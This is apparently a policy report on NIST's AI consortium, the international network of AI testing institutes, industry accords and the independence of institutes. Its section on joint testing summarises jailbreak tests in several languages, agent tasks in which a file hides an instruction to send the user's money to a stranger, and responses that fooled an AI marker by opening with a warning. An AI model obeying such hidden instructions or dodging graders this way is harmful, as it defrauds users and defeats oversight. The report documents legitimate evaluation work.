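An institute can get opinions from an advisory board, but its testers also need data, equipment and practical knowledge that companies have. A consortium lets the institute obtain these from many organisations under one standard contract. It also lets companies help decide how officials measure their products, so the terms of membership matter as much as the members' contributions.

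### What an institute lacks

A measurement agency can design a test of whether an AI assistant leaks patients' records, but hospitals know which assistants their staff use and how leaks happen. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the founding notice for the American consortium, asked members for expertise, for models, data or products, and for infrastructure. It also asked for space to host visiting researchers and workshops.

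The US centre has needed outside help even to run open-weight models. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that the centre looked for companies that could quickly set up newly released models without keeping the test data. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than a small public laboratory usually owns.

Testers also need unpublished test questions. In March 2026 NIST (2026) told its outside advisers that research agreements gave the centre private benchmarks, as well as company data on how AI is spreading through the economy. It listed the evaluator METR, the research organisation RAND, Scale AI and the consortium's 290-odd members among its partners. The centre gets unreleased frontier models through separate agreements with individual developers.

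Companies can also help by using the results. NIST can't order anyone to follow its guidelines, and a bank is more likely to adopt a test that its own engineers helped to design. ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023) quotes another reason for a consortium from Jacob Taylor, a NIST adviser, who said the institute had to be "highly interactive" because the technology was changing so quickly.

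### The NIST consortium, 2023 to 2026

NIST invited organisations to join the consortium on 2 November 2023, the day after the Commerce Department announced the US institute. It planned nine kinds of work for the consortium, including benchmarks for harmful capabilities, guidance on red-teaming and tools for authenticating digital content. By 15 January 2024 NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Just over 200 organisations became the first members that February, and membership later passed 280, so fewer than half of the letters led to membership.

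The Trump administration changed the consortium's purpose before it changed the name. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new agreement, which dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted from them. In the agreement, NIST also asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". By June NIST had stopped accepting new letters.

On 29 May 2026, NIST (2026) renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and reopened it to applicants, in notice 91 FR 32007 of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Members who joined to find out whether AI systems are safe now belong to a group whose wider aim, according to NIST's press release, includes "promoting the use of U.S.-developed AI technology and systems".

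NIST's list of the expertise it wants from members shows how far the consortium's purpose has moved. The list shrank from 17 fields in 2023 to 11 by October 2026. NIST had removed safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, human-AI teaming, socio-technical methods and fairness, and had added security vulnerabilities. It had also replaced "AI" with "super intelligence". In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", and it repeated the promise on the consortium's web page before the relaunch. On the current joining page, NIST has dropped "open and transparent" but kept the rest of the sentence, about providing a hub for interested parties.

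Some of the older work continues, including authenticating digital content. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice, lists it among 13 focus areas, along with healthcare, energy and cybersecurity.

### The first members

The table sorts the names on NIST's February 2024 list by type of organisation. One non-profit, Humane Intelligence, is listed twice, so there are 224 members. Banks, law firms and consultancies count as companies, university research centres as universities, and non-profit hospitals and research institutes as non-profits. A few organisations could fit in either of two rows, but moving them would change the shares by only a percentage point or two.

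| Type of member | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 | 52% |
| Trade associations | 11 | 5% |
| Universities | 38 | 17% |
| Civil society and other non-profits | 55 | 25% |
| Government bodies | 3 | 1% |

Businesses and their associations had 57 per cent of the places in the consortium, but few of the companies built frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were members, but Elon Musk's xAI was not. Most of the others buy AI, build products with it or advise people who do. They included Bank of America, BP, Pfizer and a seed company, Beck's Superior Hybrids. Several members, such as BABL AI and Credo AI, sell audits or software for managing AI risks, and would gain from any standard that increased demand for what they sell.

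The non-profit row is just as mixed. It includes civil rights groups and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, but also hospitals and defence researchers. Campaigners for the public therefore had much less than a quarter of the places.

Some members said openly what they hoped to gain. In NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, Amazon's general counsel wrote that the company wanted to "help inform international standards in the interest of our customers". Adobe looked forward to guidance on authenticating digital content, and mentioned that it was already helping to advance a technical standard for this purpose. A company with years of experience in a subject is well placed to contribute, but it also has the most to gain if NIST recommends the method it already uses.

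### How an organisation joins

An applicant starts with a letter of interest, which NIST estimates takes about five minutes to submit. The letter describes the role the organisation wants, its expertise, and the products or data it would bring. It should leave out trade secrets, because NIST won't treat anything in it as confidential. Foreign organisations can apply, but individuals can't.

NIST expects to review applicants' letters about twice a year and selects from the complete ones on a first-come, first-served basis. It also screens every applicant under what the *AI Consortium FAQs* describes only as "internal processes and procedures". First-come selection helps organisations that pay someone to watch the Federal Register. The screening lets NIST refuse almost anyone, and applicants have no published criteria to hold it to.

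A successful applicant signs the consortium's cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), or another agreement if it can't legally sign a CRADA. Under federal law, a government laboratory in a CRADA can contribute staff, equipment and space, but it can't pay its partner. The agency can also keep commercially valuable results from the joint work confidential for up to five years. These terms suit a company and a laboratory developing a product together better than they suit a consortium, where a small charity has to fund its own participation and the public may wait years for results meant to help everyone.

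The organisation must name every participant in the contract, including people who help informally or briefly. To add an engineer, it must ask NIST to amend the contract, and the engineer can't start until NIST returns a fully signed copy. NIST therefore knows who is working with shared data. The rule is a nuisance for a university whose doctoral students come and go. It caused more trouble in the summer of 2026, when NIST postponed changes to project teams until it had finished amending existing members' contracts.

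Existing members did not have to reapply after the relaunch, but they had to accept the consortium's new direction by signing those amendments. Membership may not be enough for the most sensitive work. According to PolicyRisk, NIST alone will decide who joins any separate national security groups, and will impose extra security requirements on those groups.

### The six task groups

NIST divided the relaunched consortium into six task groups. One writes "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that NIST intends to pass to private standards bodies. Another designs documentation cards, which are templates for describing a dataset, model, system or test. A hospital choosing between two AI products could compare their cards.

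The group on evaluation methods looks for gaps and open questions in the science of testing. The annotation group is developing a toolkit for ARIA, a NIST programme that assesses the risks and impacts of AI. The BENGAL group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. It wants intelligence analysts to be able to use language models with confidence. NIST is also restarting the original consortium's chemical and biological security group, whose work is the closest match to the severe risks that the US centre tests for.

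### What members may say in public

NIST limits what members can say about the consortium to a single approved paragraph. In it, the member states that it is collaborating with NIST on measurement science, and that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product. NIST tells members that "any further public statements should not be made" and warns that it will take "appropriate action" against those who go beyond the approved text. Members may repost NIST's own news on social media, but they must send drafts of opinion articles to NIST for its public affairs office to review and clear.

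NIST has good reason to control advertising. A start-up that described its software as "developed with NIST" would have an advantage over its competitors, and customers could easily mistake membership for approval.

NIST's restriction on public statements by consortium members is broad enough to cover criticism. If a civil rights group in the consortium thought a draft on testing ignored discrimination, it could object in a meeting, but it would need NIST's clearance to make the same point in a newspaper. NIST would then be deciding whether the public could read a complaint about its own project. It could protect its name with a narrower rule that bans members only from implying endorsement or revealing confidential data.

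### What the consortium has produced

There is little public evidence of what the consortium did in its first two years. When it relaunched in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

The most visible related work is two outlines for zero drafts, one on testing and one on documenting datasets and models. NIST had released both for public comment by March 2026. They came from a pilot project on standards, and two of the consortium's task groups now work on the same subjects. Members may also have supplied benchmarks and data that the US centre uses privately. If so, NIST has benefited, but little of that benefit has reached the hospitals and small businesses that were supposed to get better tests.

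NIST can also get industry's views without a consortium. Its public request for information on the security of AI agents drew about 400 submissions, more than the consortium has members. Respondents didn't have to pass a screening or sign a contract first. To justify its paperwork, a consortium has to offer something an open request can't, such as shared data or months of joint experiments.

NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", but outsiders have no easy way to tell whether they did. On the joining page, updated on 20 October, NIST refers to "ongoing Consortium activities" but offers the complete list only to members. Scale AI's DualChem benchmark appeared that month, but it came from the company's partnership with the US centre rather than from the consortium. NIST could show whether activities had resumed by publishing a page every three months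 listing which groups had met, who had attended and what they had finished.

### Other ways to organise industry

| Body | Members | Who leads it | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST consortium | More than 280 organisations of many kinds | NIST | Measurement methods and draft standards |
| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier model developers | The member companies | Sharing information and safety practices |
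| AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Companies and a government agency | The agency and its leading corporate members | Open-source testing software |
| Korean consortium | 24 organisations at launch | The Korean institute | Joint research and evaluation |
| White House accord | 6 companies | The companies | Internal controls, audits and shared standards |

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that develop frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024, and the next year the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. If one developer finds a new way around its model's safeguards, it can warn five competitors the same day. Sending the same warning to a consortium of 280 organisations would be reckless. But the companies choose the forum's subjects and decide what to publish, so the public has no say in its priorities. The forum also joined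 the NIST consortium alongside its four founders, so those companies could argue for the same position there both individually and through the forum.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation gives large companies an official role. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, set it up in 2023 as a non-profit subsidiary. Seven "premier" members, including the agency itself, Google, IBM and Microsoft, set its direction, while about 60 general members had no such power. This formally gives big companies more influence than they have in the NIST consortium, but it is public which companies have it, and a rival who suspects that the foundation's software favours one of them can read the code. A NIST consortium member with three engineers on a task group may have just as much influence without outsiders knowing.

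Korea's institute opened in November 2024 with a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies. A group that small can do joint research without much bureaucracy, but a few large companies could also dominate it. In Korea, those companies include the main domestic developers of the models the institute studies.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves safety work almost entirely to companies. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee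 of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the accord could grow into another company-only consortium. The accord creates no legal duties, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

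The White House's AI task force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its head, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

The outside audit is the most valuable of the four layers because it is the only one that involves someone from outside the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal, and the article's subtitle is about who audits the auditors. That is the right question, even though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from strict rules on who may perform them. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays, and who reports to the company's own directors, has reasons to soften its criticism. The accord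 would be much stronger if the US centre approved the auditors and received their reports too.

Other industries have tried self-regulation with and without government supervision. American stockbroking firms that deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, a private body that writes rules and fines members who break them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme started without outside audits or penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that the programme's members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The White House accord adds audits but no penalties. If Clayton approves a self-regulatory organisation, the important question will be whether it can fine or expel a company such as OpenAI,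 and whether expulsion would harm the company.

### How companies could steer the results

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the interests of the industry it is meant to oversee. NIST isn't a regulator, but companies still have reason to influence it, because its definitions and methods often end up in contracts, standards and laws.

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of capture in AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting as a way for industry to gain influence, 13 described advocacy, ten described the capture of academic research, and nine described information management. These counts reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how often capture occurs. Still, a consortium gives companies obvious opportunities to set agendas and manage information.

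Agenda-setting can be hard to notice because it happens before anyone writes a draft. NIST has asked its testing group to help people determine whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. A chatbot could pass such a test and still help someone poison a reservoir, because poisoning is not its intended use. This kind of standard would suit developers, since their products would be tested against goals they set themselves. Nobody has shown that a company asked for this wording, and NIST has another group for chemical and biological risks. But if the testing standard is widely adopted and the other group's work stays private, most buyers will use a definition of good testing that leaves out misuse.

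Staff time also affects how much influence a member has. Suppose a large developer assigns three full-time engineers to a task group, and a consumer charity can spare one person for half a day a week. If a full-time year is 1,700 hours, the engineers put in 5,100 hours, 30 times the charity's total of about 170. The engineers will write most of the text and run most of the experiments, and they can answer objections before the charity has read the latest version. The result can reflect their employer's way of working even if they act in good faith.

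A company can also influence a test through the data it supplies. It might share examples of failures it has already fixed and withhold those it hasn't. The owner of a private benchmark knows the questions, and outsiders can't easily check whether they are fair. Scale AI, for example, provides benchmarks to the US centre, and in 2025 Meta bought a 49 per cent non-voting stake in it. A test from Scale AI may be sound, but the centre should have an independent reviewer inspect the questions before it uses them to compare Meta's models with a competitor's.

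Drafts that become standards offer the most lasting influence. NIST plans to turn its outlines into full drafts, revise them with interested parties and submit them to standards bodies. Delegates to those bodies can change anything, but in practice they tend to edit the draft they are given. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act, and European committees often build on international texts. A definition that a few engineers agreed on in an American task group could therefore end up with legal force in Germany.

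Companies are well represented at the later stages too. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), it found that about 55 per cent of the 143 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies, which is close to the companies' share of NIST's first members. A charity that loses an argument in the consortium will probably face some of the same companies again when the draft reaches a standards committee.

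### Whether the safeguards work

Defenders of the consortium cite its broad membership, which is a good argument when members want different things. A developer may prefer a short documentation card that reveals little about its training data. A bank that uses the model could be sued if it rejects loan applicants unfairly, so it will want a long one. An auditing firm will want claims it can check. When all three take part, the developer can't write the card to suit itself, even though all three are companies.

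A broad membership helps much less when the companies agree with each other. Almost all of them prefer cheap tests to expensive ones and voluntary standards to legal duties. On those questions, a consortium with 117 companies may be no more balanced than one with six. The campaigners who might object have the least time to spare and need clearance to publish their objections.

Publishing drafts for public comment is a better protection. NIST did this with its two outlines, so people with no connection to the consortium could point out what was missing. Comments usually come too late to change the basic approach, but a bad idea is harder to defend once outsiders have read it. NIST should continue to publish drafts early, and should also name the organisations that wrote each part and explain why it rejected major objections. Readers could then easily see whether one company had written most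 of a standard.

NIST also has the final say. It chooses the subjects, and it told applicants in 2023 that it could not guarantee to use what they offered. Companies therefore cannot simply vote their preferences through. This does not protect the consortium from the government, since NIST states that activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities", as members had already seen with the new agreement of March 2025.

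The final say is also only as useful as NIST's own expertise, as the agency learned from a mistake in cryptography. In 2006 it approved a method of generating random numbers that the National Security Agency had promoted. Outside researchers warned the next year that the method might contain a back door, but NIST kept it until 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened their suspicion. NIST's advisory committee on technology reviewed the mistake and recommended that the agency hire more cryptographers, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. A company could gain similar influence if its experts, like the NSA's, knew more than NIST's.

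Developers employ far more specialists than the US centre can afford. NIST can probably tell when a proposed documentation card is too vague, so consortium members can safely write the first draft. It would have much more difficulty judging whether a developer's proposed limit for dangerous hacking ability was too generous. For questions like that, NIST should ask members for data and criticism but write the draft itself.

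## Testing jointly with institutes abroad

A national institute can get technical help from companies at home, but it may have nobody who reads Telugu or knows how fraudsters write in Kiswahili. Institutes abroad can supply such people. They also have to test many of the same models with too few staff, so they have good reason to share the work of building tests. If they agree on methods, scores from Singapore and London will be comparable.

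Joint testing can also benefit developers, who would otherwise face separate demands from each government that wants time with a new model. In December 2024 the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together. According to NIST, they ran "separate but complementary tests" during one limited period of access and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release.

### The international network

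The governments that met in Seoul on 21 May 2024 agreed only to work towards a network, which its members launched in San Francisco six months later with the United States as the first chair. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had joined the Seoul agreement, as CFG recorded, but were not among the founders. Kenya became a founder without having joined that agreement. ANSA's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes makes debut* (2024) lists the four priorities the members chose as research, testing, guidance and inclusion.

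The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name on 9 December 2025, a week after the members met in San Diego. Some later accounts wrongly date the change to February 2026. Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time. The role lets it help shape the network's work but gives it no authority over the other members.

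MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of a word that Britain and the United States had already dropped from the names of their own institutes. The "measurement" in the new name is easier for governments with different politics to support, but their differences remain. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the US centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science, two aims that conflict whenever a sound test makes an American product look bad.

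### Three joint exercises

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Subject | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October to November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | Maths, reading, general knowledge | US, UK, Singapore |
| Second, first results February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Safeguards and hacking | Singapore, Japan and Australia; UK for hacking |
| Third, results July 2025 | Unnamed open and closed models | 9 | Agents: fraud, data leaks and hacking | Singapore, France and Korea; UK, EU AI Office and Australia for hacking |

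In the pilot, three institutes gave the same questions to the same model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, and got different results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on a set of school maths problems the model scored 96.4 per cent in the American test and 89.9 per cent in Singapore's. The teams compared their code and the model's answers and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different rules for picking out the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

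On a reading test, the teams deliberately varied their methods. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. If the test had measured a dangerous ability and the governments had agreed to act on any score above 80, the same model would have crossed the limit in the United States but not in Singapore or Britain. Institutes therefore need to agree on how much effort to put into getting a model's best performance before they can agree on a limit.

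The second exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore led the work with Japan, and the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The safeguards mostly worked slightly less well in other languages than in English. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time. On privacy, however, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

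The institutes also learned how far they could trust an AI model to mark responses. It disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese responses and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. Responses that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information fooled it most often. In one case, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model being tested explained what the test required and recommended talking to a lawyer. The AI marker accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

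Canada's human reviewers judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired, so a prompt meant to tempt the model into breaking copyright described something legal. Vij and colleagues named the two models but labelled the results only "Model A" and "Model B". This may have made the exercise easier to agree on, but a hospital in Nairobi choosing between the two can't tell which has the weaker safeguards in Kiswahili.

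Britain led the hacking part of the second exercise. It ran 130,000 trials of Mistral Large on a French set of questions and 800 on Cybench, a set of 40 harder tasks. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the teams applied lessons from the pilot by agreeing on their instructions beforehand and all using Inspect, the British institute's software, which made the results quicker to review.

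### Agents are harder to compare

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In some tasks, the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed about 46 per cent of the fraud and data-leak tasks and the smaller one about 23 per cent.

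These figures reflect competence as well as safety. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, couldn't use the tools. In English, the agent failed about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks because it could not carry them out. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Canada's team found that the smaller model resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because it was worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expected such models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

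The differences between languages are also uncertain because each model attempted 156 tasks per language, once each, so chance alone could move a score near 50 per cent by about eight points in either direction. The AI markers were less reliable than before, too. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent.

For the hacking part, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models on Cybench and an easier set of 79 puzzles, changing one setting at a time. Different instructions and tools made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), barely helped. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, may have mattered more. On the easier puzzles, the testers found signs of such faults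 in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. Without reading the transcripts, a tester could have wrongly attributed these failures to the model's lack of hacking ability.

The joint report mistakenly swaps the names of two models in its closing recommendations. In the results, Model E got worse when the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while Model F did not. The error is small, but a group that wants to set the standard for careful evaluation should have had someone outside the project check its report.

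The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, participated less as the three exercises went on. Its institute helped lead the pilot and helped analyse the hacking results of the second exercise. It was not among the participants in the third, although the testers used its version of Cybench.

The members turned these lessons into their first joint guide in July 2026, 20 months after the pilot. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is mainly for evaluators who don't work for the developers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers choosing a test, recording the settings, bringing out a model's full ability and finding errors. It deals with automated tests of language models.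 The members plan to address agents next, but their pace is slow given that developers release new agents every few months.

### What smaller institutes gain

Kenya's institute would struggle to build an international test of AI agents alone. Through the network, it contributed ten fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, which the other members translated and ran in nine languages. Australia joined the second exercise before it had announced an institute, by drawing on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A small team also gets free software and can learn from others' mistakes.

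The network can't make up for a shortage of staff. Canada's institute started with C$50 million over five years. In the third exercise, Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results of the hacking tests but did not run them. The UK AI Security Institute summarises advice that France's institute has published for evaluators in this position. The advice is to ask first what decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with a quick test and go further only if it finds something.

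Lack of access to unreleased models is the more serious limit. The joint exercises relied largely on open-weight models, and their purpose was to study methods rather than to decide whether a new model was safe to release. Most members have no agreement that would let them test the next model from OpenAI or Anthropic before its launch. Kenya could write an excellent test for fraud in Kiswahili and still be unable to run it on a new model until Kenyans were already using the product.

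A member institute with early access could solve part of this problem by running its partners' tests along with its own and sending them the results. The developer would have to agree, but it would not have to give anyone else access to the model. The arrangement would still depend on that institute keeping its access, which Britain partly lost in September when the White House asked to test new models first.

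### China's place beside the network

China signed the declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 but does not belong to the network. It has its own association of research organisations, and in July 2025 it proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization. Members of the network have worked on Chinese languages without China's participation. In the second exercise, Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese responses and Australia ran a separate test in Mandarin.

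Western institutes already test Chinese open-weight models after their release, but Chinese developers have little reason to adopt methods that their own government had no part in writing. There is a good argument for keeping China out of tests on weapons and hacking, since the questions themselves could help an attacker, but it doesn't apply to most of what the network has published. For example, the finding that two laboratories can get different scores by cutting off a model's answer at different lengths is not sensitive, and Chinese testers could help to improve the guidance.

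### The Paris Call

Governments and companies agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. The signers promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and create a public repository for them. They also mentioned the network as a way to make results comparable across countries. A shared format would be useful because the pilot showed that a score means little without the settings used to produce it.

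Developers made weaker promises about outside testing. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), they agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep this promise without changing anything it does. The commitment to build mechanisms for shutting models down is firmer, since it covers training and internal use as well as released products. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and points out that it sets no shared limits on risk.

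The list of signers changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society groups. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation. The declaration remains open to new signers.

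The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Of the network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan were on the list of 10 November. The network can't treat the Paris Call as its own programme while most of its members have not agreed to it.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring in the missing governments through the Manchester Compact, which it wants the G20 to agree in 2027. The G20's members include both the United States and China. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Politico report in September that Burnham wanted Britain to act as an honest broker. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 is a better forum for such an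 agreement than the network or the Paris Call, but it usually works by consensus, so either country could insist on a text that places almost no demands on its developers.

The British institute has about two weeks from Burnham's announcement on 30 November to publish details of its promised standards for the G20 meeting in Miami. The network took 20 months to produce one guide to automated tests. The institute can probably produce a useful draft in two weeks, but other countries will have had little chance to shape it. They might accept it more readily if it built on the network's guide, which experts from ten governments have already discussed.

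Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, to help them make frontier models safe. This could mean training testers, lending staff or running tests on a partner's behalf. The institute can't do much of this without neglecting its own tests. The Prime Minister's Office announced no budget or partner countries for the offer. Britain can share its methods freely but needs developers' consent to share what it learns from their unreleased models.

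The government intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This makes some sense, because a developer can avoid one country's rules more easily than twenty countries'. But it gives the least willing G20 government influence over when Britain legislates. A legal right of access to models would give Britain more to offer its partners in 2027.

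## Checking independence and measuring influence

A government that accepts the UK institute's help, or a hospital manager who reads a British or American report on a new model, needs to know whose wishes could affect the results. Both should also ask whether anyone acts on what the testers find, because a prime minister can ignore a well-protected body and listen closely to one that a minister could close tomorrow.

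### Independent from whom?

Ministers can put pressure on testers by replacing an institute's head, cutting its budget or holding back a report, while companies can withhold their next model or offer a tester a job. Protecting testers from one can make them more dependent on the other. For example, an institute that charged developers for tests would need less money from the Treasury but would have a new reason to please them.

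Formal independence is the freedom a body's rules guarantee, and actual independence is how free it is in practice. Political scientists have tried to measure both in older regulators, such as those for telecoms and electricity. Fabrizio Gilardi built the best-known index of formal independence in 2002 by adapting one that economists used for central banks. He read the laws governing each agency and gave it marks between 0 and 1 in five groups, covering its head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. On dismissal, an agency gets 1 if nobody can remove the head, 0.67 if removal is allowed only for reasons unrelated to policy, 0.33 if the law doesn't mention dismissal, and 0 if whoever appointed the head can remove them at will. Gilardi averaged the marks within each group and then averaged the five results.

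Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop objected in 2012 that a simple average treats every rule as equally informative. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each rule reveals about an agency's independence. In *Shall the law set them free?* (2013), they judged actual independence by the turnover of agency heads and found that agencies with stronger legal protection were also more independent in practice. Martino Maggetti (2007) compared European agencies' freedom from both politicians and regulated companies, and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The two results are compatible because legal protection can increase independence on average even if some agencies are independent without it and others are not independent despite having it.

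Turnover is a poor guide for bodies as young as the AI institutes. Counting departures would make the US centre's loss of two directors in 2026 look much like the UK institute's change from an interim director to a permanent one.

### Six questions

The check below gives 2 points where a law or binding rule protects the body, 1 where the protection is partial or rests on practice, and 0 where there is little or none.

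| Question | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the head? | 1. Ministers can move the director to another post, but civil service rules make dismissal difficult. | 0. The commerce secretary can replace the director, and the department dropped one within days in April 2026. | 1. The Commission can reassign the director, but EU staff law limits dismissal. |
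| Who sets the budget? | 1. The Treasury sets it, but for several years at a time. | 1. Congress votes the money, but only for a year at a time. | 1. The European Parliament and member states vote the EU budget, but the Commission decides how to staff the Office. |
| Is access a legal right? | 0. Developers share unreleased models voluntarily. | 0. The centre relies on voluntary agreements. | 2. The Office can demand documents and the model itself on pain of a fine, though perhaps only after release. |
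| Who decides on publication? | 1. The institute regularly publishes its findings, but no law stops ministers from blocking a report. | 0. Administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports in June 2026. | 1. The Commission decides, but it must publish most of its scientific panel's opinions. |
| How are industry ties handled? | 1. Staff must manage conflicts of interest, but the strictest rules on later jobs cover senior officials. | 1. Officials must stay out of matters in which they have a financial interest, but most can go straight to a developer. | 2. The Commission can restrict an official's related jobs for two years, and scientific panel members may not work for AI providers. |
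| Can the body be closed without a law? | 0. The prime minister could close it by announcement. | 0. The commerce secretary could close it, because no Act of Congress establishes it. | 1. The Commission could dissolve the Office, but only a change to the AI Act could end its functions. |
| Total out of 12 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The questions on access and industry ties measure independence from companies, and the other four measure independence from political superiors. The EU AI Office gets all 4 points on companies but only 4 out of 8 on politicians, because it is part of the Commission. The British and American bodies each get 1 out of 4 on companies. Britain scores higher than the United States only on the questions about the body's head and about publication. Its point for publication reflects habit, and a prime minister could silence the UK institute without any new powers.

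Congress could raise the last American score. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make the centre harder to close, but officials could still keep its reports private unless the law also covered publication.

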